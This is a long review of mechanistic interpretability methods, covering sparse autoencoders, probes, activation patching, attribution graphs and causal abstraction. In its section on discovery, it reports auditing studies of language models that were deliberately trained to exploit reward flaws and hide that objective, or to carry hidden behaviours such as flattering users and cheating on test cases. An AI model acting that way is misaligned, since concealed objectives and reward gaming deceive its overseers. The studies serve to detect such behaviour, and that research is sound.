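Two dimensions can hold three features if their directions are 120 degrees apart: φ₁ = (1, 0), φ₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and φ₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two directions is −0.5. We can read each feature by taking the dot product of the activation with its direction and setting negative results to zero, since a feature's strength cannot be negative.

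| Active features, each with strength 1 | Activation | Dot products | Readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are exact when one feature is active. With two, they pick out the right features but give each a strength of 0.5 instead of 1. With all three, the directions cancel out, so every reading is 0.

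How much this matters depends on how rare the features are. If each is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, only about 1% of the inputs with any active feature have more than one. If each is active on half of inputs, the figure is 57%.

The first number in these activations responds to all three features. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Superposition makes some units polysemantic because there are fewer units than features, but units can be polysemantic without it, so polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, though people often treat them as evidence of it. For example, two features along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) don't overlap, because the directions are at right angles, but both numbers respond to both features. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network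 had enough neurons for every feature, and conclude that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis.

### Learning the dictionary

In a real model, nobody knows the directions in advance. Sparse coding, a technique from neuroscience and signal processing, looks for a large dictionary of directions in which a few entries add up to each activation. Once the dictionary is known, searching for the smallest strengths that reproduce an activation can do better than taking dot products. In the example, the non-negative strengths that produce (0.5, 0.87) all have the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t), and the smallest are (1, 1, 0), the correct answer.

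Running such a search for every activation of a language model would take too long. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces it with a small network that estimates the strengths in one step. Its encoder computes

z = max(0, W_in h + b_in),

and its decoder rebuilds the activation as

D(z) = W_out z + b_out.

Each column of W_out is one dictionary entry, with length one, and z lists the strengths. Training minimises

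‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

over many activations. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, which pushes most of them to zero. Counting the non-zero strengths would match the aim more closely, but small adjustments to the weights usually leave a count unchanged, so training would get no signal from it. The columns need a fixed length because the SAE could otherwise halve every strength and double every column, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser.

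The one-step encoder has limits that the search does not. To give feature 1 a strength of 1 whether or not feature 2 or 3 is also active, as the example requires, the encoder's weights for feature 1 would have to be at right angles to both φ₂ and φ₃. In a plane, only the zero vector meets that condition.

The SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) illustrate the usual scale. Those for the smaller Gemma 2 model had 73,728 entries, 32 for each dimension, of which between 80 and 320 were active on an average token. Training one on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

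The entries come without labels. To label an entry, Korznikov and colleagues collected up to 15 texts that activated it most strongly and asked GPT-4o-mini to describe what the texts had in common. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini was then given the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the entry, and predicted which ones did. The share of correct predictions is the entry's interpretability score.

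Labels obtained in this way can be badly wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports an entry that identified Italian items almost perfectly but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who searched the labels for "Italy" would have missed it.

### Faults in the dictionary

Researchers usually call each entry a feature, which assumes that the SAE has found something the model itself uses. Several known faults make that assumption doubtful.

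Shrinkage follows from the loss. Suppose one feature has true strength a, and its entry already points in the right direction. The SAE then minimises (a − z)² + λz, and the minimum is at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1 is recorded as 0.9 and anything below 0.1 as zero. Newer variants largely avoid this measurement error. Gated SAEs compute separately whether an entry is active and how strongly. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each entry and leave values above it unchanged, while top-k SAEs keep the k largest values. Barez and colleagues warn that better reconstruction at the same sparsity does not reliably make an SAE more useful.

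Dead entries, which almost never activate, also weaken measurement because they leave fewer entries to cover what the model represents. They can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. Careful training can nearly eliminate them. In Korznikov and colleagues' work, only 0.1% of entries were dead.

Absorption is harder to fix because it lowers the penalty. In the standard example, one entry responds to words that start with S and another to the word "short", so both should be active on "short". If their directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, the penalty is 2λ. A single entry pointing halfway between them, with strength 1.41, reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The SAE therefore tends to learn a "short" entry that includes the starts-with-S direction, and the general entry doesn't activate on that word. In a hospital, an entry for "symptom" might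 miss chest pain for the same reason, even though it works on most other symptoms. Absorption can also make measurements unreliable, and it is difficult to notice without a linear probe for comparison.

When researchers enlarge the dictionary, an entry for "bank" may split into one for investment banks and one for river banks, which is an improvement, but it may also split into detectors for particular words. If the number of concepts depends on the dictionary size researchers chose, an entry is weak evidence that the model has a single corresponding structure.

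The random seed, which sets the starting weights, also affects which features an SAE learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seed. In SAEs with 131,000 entries, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features appeared across different seeds. An audit report that relied on one of the other features might be impossible to reproduce with a different seed, even on the same model and data.

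A later study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), makes this less alarming. For each feature, it estimated how likely a similar one is to reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But they were not just noise, because different runs found the same low-dimensional subspaces and divided them into different features. A circle of weekdays could plausibly behave like this, with each run finding the plane of the circle but choosing different feature directions within it.

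An SAE without any of these faults could still fail on causal use, because training rewards it for rebuilding the whole activation, including any parts that later layers ignore. Barez and colleagues recommend testing whether removing an entry removes the concept from the model's answers, whether activating the entry alone produces the concept, and whether the effect matches the entry's name.

### Detecting known concepts

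If SAEs find a model's real concepts, a classifier built on a few SAE features should need less data than an ordinary probe and be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. On AxBench, ready-made SAE features did far worse than linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions that would suit SAEs better.

They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page, and trained probes on activations from the larger Gemma 2 model. The SAE probes used the 16 or 128 entries whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They then tested whether adding SAE probes to the options would help a practitioner who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data and applies it to new data.

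With plenty of balanced data, a practitioner would have chosen an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score on new data would have fallen slightly. The results were similar when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When some training labels were wrong, SAE probes also showed no advantage in a direct comparison with logistic regression.

SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed from the training texts. One entry detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with a score of 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing, but its score fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. A reader could not have predicted this drop from the entry's label, "mentions of living rooms".

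An earlier Anthropic study had found a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues identified a possible reason. The earlier study used each entry's highest value across all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes on 19.6% of tasks instead of 2.2%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through a simple attention mechanism, the SAE share fell to 8.7%.

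Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results in March 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They trained on about 4,000 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other datasets, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Some test prompts looked harmful but were not, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

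A linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE entry could not fit the training data well. A combination of about 20 entries fit it well but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that this did not fairly test whether SAEs decompose activations well. Even a perfect SAE might not help a classifier generalise, because "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts. Smith and colleagues accept this as a possible explanation.

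The objection does not apply to another of their measurements. They trained an ordinary linear probe, which could use any number of entries, on the SAE's reconstructions. On the new prompts it scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than a probe on the original activations, but on the training data it scored only about 0.001 lower. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar inputs. Whatever the explanation, a linear probe is the better starting point for anyone who already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples.

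### Comparisons with random dictionaries

High interpretability scores may also be weaker evidence than they seem. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The result in its title is awkward because a transformer with random weights has learned nothing. Korznikov and colleagues instead randomised parts of the SAE. In one version, the dictionary directions stayed at random values while the rest of the SAE was trained. In another, the encoder's weights stayed random. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

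The third version came close to a normal SAE on every test. Its interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the normal SAE. It did as well on an editing test, in which the experimenters copy entries from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and check that the model now gives Japan as the country Paris is in but still gives French as its language.

This version is less random than it sounds, because a cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature can therefore end up with a cosine of 0.6 to it. Completely fixed directions explained 58% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for a normal SAE, and scored at most 0.62 on editing, against 0.72 or more, so normal training does improve on them in these respects. But random directions matched trained ones, at 0.70, on detecting a concept with a single entry. With tens of thousands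 of entries, some will fit any given concept by chance, so a good score on that test is weak evidence of the SAE's quality.

Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs more directly on artificial data, where they could compare the learned dictionary with the true features. They placed 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and set the SAEs to the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, and a top-k SAE recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. When every feature was equally common, the top-k SAE recovered 99.9% of them and the other three recovered almost none.

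The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones, and the large difference between types of SAE suggests that design matters a great deal. Still, the bias towards common features is a problem for anyone using an SAE to look for something rare, such as an unusual drug reaction in clinical notes.

### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results come from testing SAEs on the wrong kind of task. Probing and steering start from a concept already chosen. SAEs have an advantage when the researcher is still looking for the concept, because they produce a list short enough to search but more precise than keywords or topics.

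Their main example is a study by Movva and colleagues of what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, selected the entries that predicted engagement, and had a language model name them. This produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than asking a language model directly or using topic models, and human raters found them more helpful.

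Faults in the SAE matter less in this kind of work. Once an entry has led researchers to suspect that headlines about protest attract readers, they can label the headlines for protest themselves and test the idea without the SAE. An entry that misses a third of the cases it should detect may still lead them to the right concept.

The two negative studies contain examples of this. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the entries best at separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting them. The researchers corrected the data before training, which probably improved their linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found an entry for ungrammatical text that did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and many of the labels turned out to be wrong. But they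 later found the same labeling errors with logistic regression. SAEs can clearly help with discovery, but they may not be the best method for it.

Marks also sees a use for SAEs in removing a known concept without labelled examples of it. In earlier work, he and colleagues studied a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies, partly by relying on gender. They identified the SAE features related to gender and switched them off, without needing data that separated gender from profession. A hospital could try the same method on a model that relies on the patient's sex. But simply deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well, and Marks says this made him less confident that the method would work on harder cases.

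The best-known success in discovery is an auditing experiment by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). They trained a language model to exploit flaws in how its answers were rewarded and to conceal this objective when questioned. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, some with the help of SAEs. The fourth could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

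The successful teams could also read the training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of SAEs, or even of access to the weights. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning and needs no SAE, was a good baseline in the experiment. The experiment involved four teams and one model, and it shows that SAEs can be part of a successful audit but not how much they add.

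In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea on a larger scale. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and then made ten guesses about the behaviour.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools raised this to between 52% and 58%. They all had another language model write varied prompts, and none used the model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. At best, they helped the agent find a hidden scepticism towards AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1, because entries about regulation and criticism of government suggested what to ask. With either of two prompt-based tools, the agent found it in 15 runs.

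According to Peng and colleagues, SAEs should suit tasks like discovering an unknown behaviour, so this result counts against their position. But the agent may partly explain the result. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that fitted only the test cases. The SAE showed entries about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues think more capable agents may make better use of such evidence, and today's best models are far more capable than Claude Haiku 4.5. The hidden behaviours they studied also came from narrow additional training, which may make them easier to find than problems that develop during a model's main training.

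### SAEs in late 2026

SAEs remain a standard research tool. Barez and colleagues recommend them for open-ended exploration and suggest probes or other supervised methods when the concept is known. They advise treating an SAE's dictionary as one workable decomposition among several, and reporting how stable its features are across random seeds. Transcoders, which are related networks that model what an MLP does to its input, have become important for tracing circuits.

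Researchers can use published SAEs for the Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 families and for Llama 3.1 8B instead of training their own. On Neuronpedia, a public website, anyone can type in a sentence and see which dictionary entries respond. Google DeepMind gave SAE research lower priority after its 2025 results, but Smith and colleagues kept SAEs as one tool among others, particularly for investigating failures nobody can explain.

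One of these uses does not require access to the model an organisation runs. A bank whose customer assistant runs on a supplier's machines could pass its complaint letters through an open model with a published SAE and see which entries distinguish the complaints it upheld from those it rejected. Smith and colleagues point out that this works because the aim is to learn about the data. The bank might discover that it rarely upholds complaints in one format, but it would learn nothing about how the supplier's model processes them.

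## Circuits, causal abstraction and the testing of mechanisms

Researchers look for circuits to learn how one feature in a model leads to another and which features the answer depends on. Even a perfect dictionary of features would only list what the model's activations contain. To find circuits, researchers treat the network as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the connections between them. The researcher chooses the nodes, which can be single neurons, attention heads or whole MLPs. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a part of this graph that contains at least one path from input to output.

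*Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses a definition from the philosophy of science, in which a mechanism is a structure that performs a function because of its parts, what the parts do and how they are organised. A circuit gives the parts and their connections, but to describe the mechanism, researchers must also work out what each part does.

### Activation patching, step by step

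Much of this research uses one simple task, in which a language model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To find the components that produce this answer, a researcher writes a corrupted version in which Mary gives the apple, which makes "John" the right answer. The researcher also chooses a metric F, usually the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John".

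The researcher runs the model on the original sentence and stores its activations, then runs it on the corrupted sentence and records F. In a third run, also on the corrupted sentence, the researcher overwrites the activation of one component, k, with its stored value and lets all later components recompute. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, give the usual score for k:

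Δ(k) = F(corrupted run with k patched) − F(corrupted run).

Suppose F is 3 on the original sentence and −3 on the corrupted one. If patching an attention head raises F from −3 to 1, the head scores 4, which is two-thirds of the gap of 6 between the two runs.

A high score means that restoring k moves the answer towards the original one, but the model may not need k. Imagine a network in which components A and B each detect which name is repeated, and C writes the correct answer if either of them has detected it. Patching A into the corrupted run restores the answer, because C responds to A, so A scores 6. B and C also score 6. But putting A's corrupted activation into the original run doesn't change the answer, because B still works, and corrupting B alone doesn't change it either, because A still works. C is the only component that changes the answer when it is corrupted alone.

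To test a whole circuit, the researcher lets its components work normally and holds all the others at their corrupted values.

| Components that work normally | F | Sufficient for the right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 3 | Yes, but not minimal |
| A and C | 3 | Yes, and minimal |
| B and C | 3 | Yes, and minimal |
| A and B | −3 | No |
| C | −3 | No |

A circuit is sufficient if it produces the behaviour by itself, and a sufficient circuit is minimal if removing any one component stops it from doing so. A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it. In this network only C is necessary, and there are two minimal circuits. Real models also have backups. Wang and colleagues found attention heads in the small language model GPT-2 that take over the Mary-and-John task when the heads that normally perform it are disabled.

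Results also depend on what the researcher puts in place of an activation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, had a small Qwen model choose between two cities as the capital of a country, and selected 12 neurons with a strong effect on the answer. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the correct city by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. The effect also appeared on reworded and new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions had almost no effect, because those values were nearly the same for every question. Zeroing the neurons had removed a constant that the rest of the network relied on, with no sign that it had removed information about any particular country.

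A comparison with random neurons would not have revealed this. If a hospital's analysts zeroed a group of neurons and the model's triage answer changed, they could not conclude that the neurons encode anything about the patient. They would also have to try replacing the neurons' values with those recorded when the model reads other patients' notes.

### Searching for whole circuits

Patching every connection separately takes at least one run of the model per connection, which is too slow for large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together from the gradient, the rate at which F changes with each activation a:

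estimated effect = (a in the original run − a in the corrupted run) × ∂F/∂a.

This treats the network as linear, so the estimate can be poor. A more accurate version, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two runs.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, compared such methods on four tasks. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

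(F of the circuit − F with everything ablated) / (F of the full model − F with everything ablated),

which is 1 if the circuit matches the full model. Since a larger circuit can match more easily, they measured faithfulness for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and calculated the average distance from 1. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75, where 0 is perfect. One version of integrated gradients scored 0.04 or less on the Mary-and-John task in all four models, but 0.22 on difficult school science questions in Llama 3.1 8B. These methods therefore do well on the kind of task researchers have studied most, and less well on one closer to ordinary use.

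Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit, so they could check the methods against it. The best method scored 0.81 at identifying the circuit's connections, where guessing would score 0.5. Patching each connection exactly scored only 0.28. This may be partly because they used fewer examples for this slow method, but it also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss parts that back each other up. In the network with A, B and C, corrupting A or B separately has no effect, although corrupting both destroys the answer. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well in a later competition on the same benchmark.

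### Attribution graphs

A circuit made of attention heads and MLPs can be faithful and still hard to read, because each component may do many things. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead built circuits from features. They used transcoders, which imitate an MLP with a sparse set of features instead of rebuilding a single activation as an SAE does. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

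ŷ_ℓ = W₁→ℓ z₁ + W₂→ℓ z₂ + … + W_ℓ→ℓ z_ℓ,

where z₁ lists the strengths of the features at layer 1, and so on. A feature that several successive layers would otherwise pass along can then appear once, which shortens the paths in the graph.

Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a replacement model. It predicted the same next token as the original in only about half of cases, so the researchers adjust it for each prompt. They add the remaining errors back as fixed terms and keep the attention patterns from the original run. The adjusted model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, and the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection between them. For example, a "Texas" feature with strength 2 and a connection of weight 0.75 to a feature that promotes "Austin" adds 1.5 to that feature's input.

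An attribution graph shows these contributions, from the prompt's tokens through the active features to the possible next tokens. The researchers prune the weak ones. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" and a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features in the original model with "California" features, it answered "Sacramento". This test on the original model is needed because the replacement model could reach the same output by a different route.

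In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even the successful graphs covered only a small part of what the model was doing. Because the method holds attention patterns fixed, its graphs also cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another, which a clinician may need to know when a model overlooks a phrase in a referral note.

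### Causal abstraction

Researchers can also start from an explanation and look for it in the network. They write the explanation as a simple algorithm with named variables, called a causal model. The causal model is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the model and making the matching change in the network always lead to matching outputs.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. To add 17 and 25, a pupil adds 7 and 5, writes 2 and carries 1, which gives 42. Adding 30 and 47 requires no carry. If the pupil works on 17 + 25 but uses the carry from 30 + 47, the result is 32. To test whether some part of a language model's activation stores the carry, a researcher runs the model on 17 + 25, replaces that part with its value from the run on 30 + 47, and checks whether the model answers 32. This is an interchange intervention. The interchange intervention accuracy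 is the share of such pairs of sums for which the model gives the same answer as the pupil's algorithm.

The researcher still has to find the right part of the activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns it by training. In the simplest case, the part is one direction φ, and the intervention replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + (φ·h_other − φ·h)φ,

where h_other is the activation from the other run. With φ = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), the reading is 2.0. If the reading in the other run is 0.5, h′ is (1.1, −0.2), which also reads 0.5, while everything at right angles to φ stays the same. Training adjusts φ until the model's outputs after such swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. For a variable that needs several dimensions, DAS learns a rotation of the whole activation and swaps a few of the rotated coordinates. Unlike a probe, which only has to predict a label, DAS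 has to find something that changes the output in the predicted way.

Mueller and colleagues hypothesised that a model answers simple multiple-choice questions by first working out the position of the right answer and then looking up its letter. DAS found a variable matching the position in each of three models, with 91% to 100% accuracy at the best layer. For the carry in addition problems, the best accuracy was 65% in Llama 3.1 and 35% in Gemma 2, the latter no better than chance. The models may not carry at all, or they may store the carry in a form that a rotation cannot isolate. SAE features did no better than individual neurons in these tests, as in the results on probing and steering.

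### Many explanations for one behaviour

A plausible explanation can fail these tests, as the carry did. A more serious worry is that too many explanations can pass. The objection from Méloux and colleagues has three steps:

1. Researchers accept an explanation if it passes their tests, such as matching the network's outputs or giving perfect interchange accuracy.
2. For the same network and the same behaviour, many incompatible explanations pass.
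3. Therefore, passing does not show that an explanation describes what the network actually does.

Their evidence for the second step comes from networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, each with about 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. When they started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 perfect ways to locate one or the other in the network.

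The simplicity of XOR may partly explain why so many explanations fit networks trained on it. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation has to match few cases, and networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations for up to four gates. But widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one.

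The problem also appears in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits with the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights. Yavuz investigated a demonstration in which the interpretability company Goodfire used an attribution graph to find 18 "Lion King" neurons in a Qwen model. When Goodfire removed them, the model answered a riddle with "Simba" instead of "Scar". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect.

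Yavuz ran a similar experiment on three smaller models, using different neurons and adding other two-step questions to the Lion King one. In each case, Yavuz replaced the values of 12 neurons with those from the first step of the question, such as who the main character of *The Lion King* is. This made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. A few neurons were often enough, and in 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer. Such pairs were more common when the model was less confident, although Yavuz chose the confidence threshold after seeing some of the data. Substituting values from an unrelated question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was general disruption.

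Méloux and colleagues suggest two responses. One is to reject the first step and make the tests stricter, for example by requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out. The other is to accept the conclusion but deny that explanations have to be unique, provided researchers can use them to predict and control the model's behaviour.

Whether the second reply works depends on the decision. A hospital that wants to know whether a patient's sex affects a triage answer can learn this from a patch that changes the answer, even if the information takes several routes through the network. An auditor who wants to certify that disabling one circuit removed the effect must rule out the other routes.

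### Maps that do the work themselves

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to isolate a variable. The circular representations of weekdays suggest that models do not always keep to simple directions, so it seems reasonable to allow more flexible maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without any limit on the map, the test becomes empty. Their theorem has five premises:

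1. The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

If all five premises hold, every algorithm for the task passes the interchange test perfectly under some map. Roughly, the second premise lets a flexible enough map identify the exact input from the activation, and the third lets it choose an activation that produces whatever output the algorithm requires, so the map can carry out the algorithm itself. Sutter and colleagues consider the premises reasonable for language models, although the second and third can fail in some settings.

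The theorem establishes only that such a map exists, so they also tried to learn one. They used the Mary-and-John task and a simple algorithm that checks the order of the names. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched Pythia models perfectly even when the models' weights were random. With a linear map, a near-perfect match appeared only in the fully trained model, and the accuracy of the match during training roughly followed the model's own performance on the task.

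One objection is that the flexible map had memorised its examples. Sutter and colleagues partly confirm this, finding that the map did badly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Testing on new inputs is therefore an important safeguard, and so is running the same search on a random network. The benchmark of Mueller and colleagues provides new inputs for this task, because its private test set uses names and objects missing from the public data.

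Restricting the map to rotations also prevents the problem, but it assumes that the model stores its variables linearly. In the 2025 competition, methods that used non-linear functions in training did substantially better at locating variables. They may have found variables that rotations miss, or the non-linear functions may have computed part of the algorithm themselves. A higher score alone is not enough to tell which happened. The same trade-off arises with probes.

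### Three accounts of one small network

A dispute about a much simpler network shows how hard it can be to choose between explanations. The network had one hidden layer and learned to combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, so the researchers could check the network's answers for all 14,400 possible pairs.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix and combines permutations by multiplying their matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu et al., 2023) studied the same kind of network and concluded that it sorts permutations into sets called cosets, such as all those that move object 5 to place 1.

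In the second account, one neuron might help to decide whether the combined permutation moves object 5 to place 1. The first permutation moves object 5 to some intermediate place, and the second fills place 1 from some intermediate place. The combination moves object 5 to place 1 exactly when these two intermediate places are the same. The network gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron computes the difference s between the values of the two intermediate places and outputs max(0, s), which is also zero when s is negative. A second neuron therefore computes max(0, −s), and the sum of the two outputs is zero only if the places match. With 25 such tests, one for each pairing of an object with a place, the network can identify the combined permutation.

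Stander and colleagues supported their account with causal experiments, but wrote that it was very hard to be confident in an interpretation even in such a simple setting. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) then identified a structure that both earlier papers had missed. The network does use matrices, but they only shuffle a small, fixed set of vectors. For five objects, these can be five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A neuron that reads the position of one vector can then take at most five values, which explains why its activations follow cosets.

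To check their account, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. If the guarantee is close to the true accuracy and takes less time to calculate than trying every input, that is evidence that the explanation captures what matters. The program ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The success is partial because the other 55% had weaker guarantees, and the networks were far simpler than any language model. Lan and colleagues cite the dispute as a reason to develop auditing standards.

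### From causal relevance to causal role

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose principles for moving from experiments to claims about mechanisms. They ask researchers to treat the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis, and to consider how much a result depends on how they measured it. They also distinguish information a model contains from information it uses, and a component's causal relevance from its causal role. For example, Yavuz's 12 neurons in the capital-city experiment were causally relevant, but their role had nothing to do with the particular country.

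Hu and colleagues draw on neuroscience, which has faced the same difficulties. Silencing one side of a mouse's motor cortex disturbed the activity that prepares a movement, but the activity soon recovered. When researchers silenced both sides, it did not recover in time. Either experiment alone would have been misleading, but together they showed that the two sides partly back each other up, like components A and B.

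Hu and colleagues' last principle is to look for what stays the same across models, tasks and training runs. They cite studies in which the algorithm remained fairly stable while the components that carried it out changed. That would weaken the objection from multiple circuits, because different circuits could be versions of one mechanism. But it does not fully answer the objection, since Méloux and colleagues also found different algorithms in the same network. Hu and colleagues have not tested whether following their principles makes explanations more reliable.

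Their advice on causal roles is easy to apply, however. Researchers should find where competing explanations predict different results and intervene there. Suppose that patching "Man" into a note about a woman with chest pain raises the score for "urgent". The model may discount women's symptoms in general, or it may have learned something specific about chest pain. Both explanations predict the higher score, but only the first predicts that the same patch will also raise the score in notes about women with broken wrists.

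## Internal states that a model can put into words

The Jacobian lens labels a model's internal states using the model's own vocabulary. With probes, dictionaries and causal abstraction, people have to supply the meaning themselves, as labelled examples, names for dictionary entries, or an algorithm to look for. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the company's Claude models. A theory about the human brain led them to it.

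### A theory of what people can report

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, is an attempt to explain why people can talk about some of what their brains do but not the rest. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped turn it into a theory about neurons, summarise it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* According to the theory, the brain has many specialised processors, for tasks like recognising faces or keeping one's balance, which work in parallel and largely in isolation. Information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a small shared workspace from which the other processors can read it.

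Gurnee and colleagues took five functional properties of such information from the theory:

1. Report: a person can put it into words when asked.
2. Control: a person can bring it to mind deliberately and hold it there.
3. Reasoning: it serves as a step on the way to a conclusion.
4. Flexible use: the same content can feed many different tasks.
5. Selectivity: most of the brain's processing does without it.

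All five concern what the information does. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether a model has experiences, and the tool works the same whether or not it does.

Researchers searched Claude for representations using only the first property, that the model can put them into words, and then tested whether those representations also had the other four. The theory could have failed this test, because the representations might have had no role except in producing words.

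### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest way to put an intermediate state into words is to treat it as if it were the final one. A language model turns its final state into scores by rescaling it and multiplying it by a fixed matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same to the state h at an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = W_U · norm(h).

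The highest-scoring tokens give a short list of words for that layer. These lists often make sense near the end of the model, but in earlier layers they tend to consist of fragments. Later layers add information to the state and also change what its directions represent.

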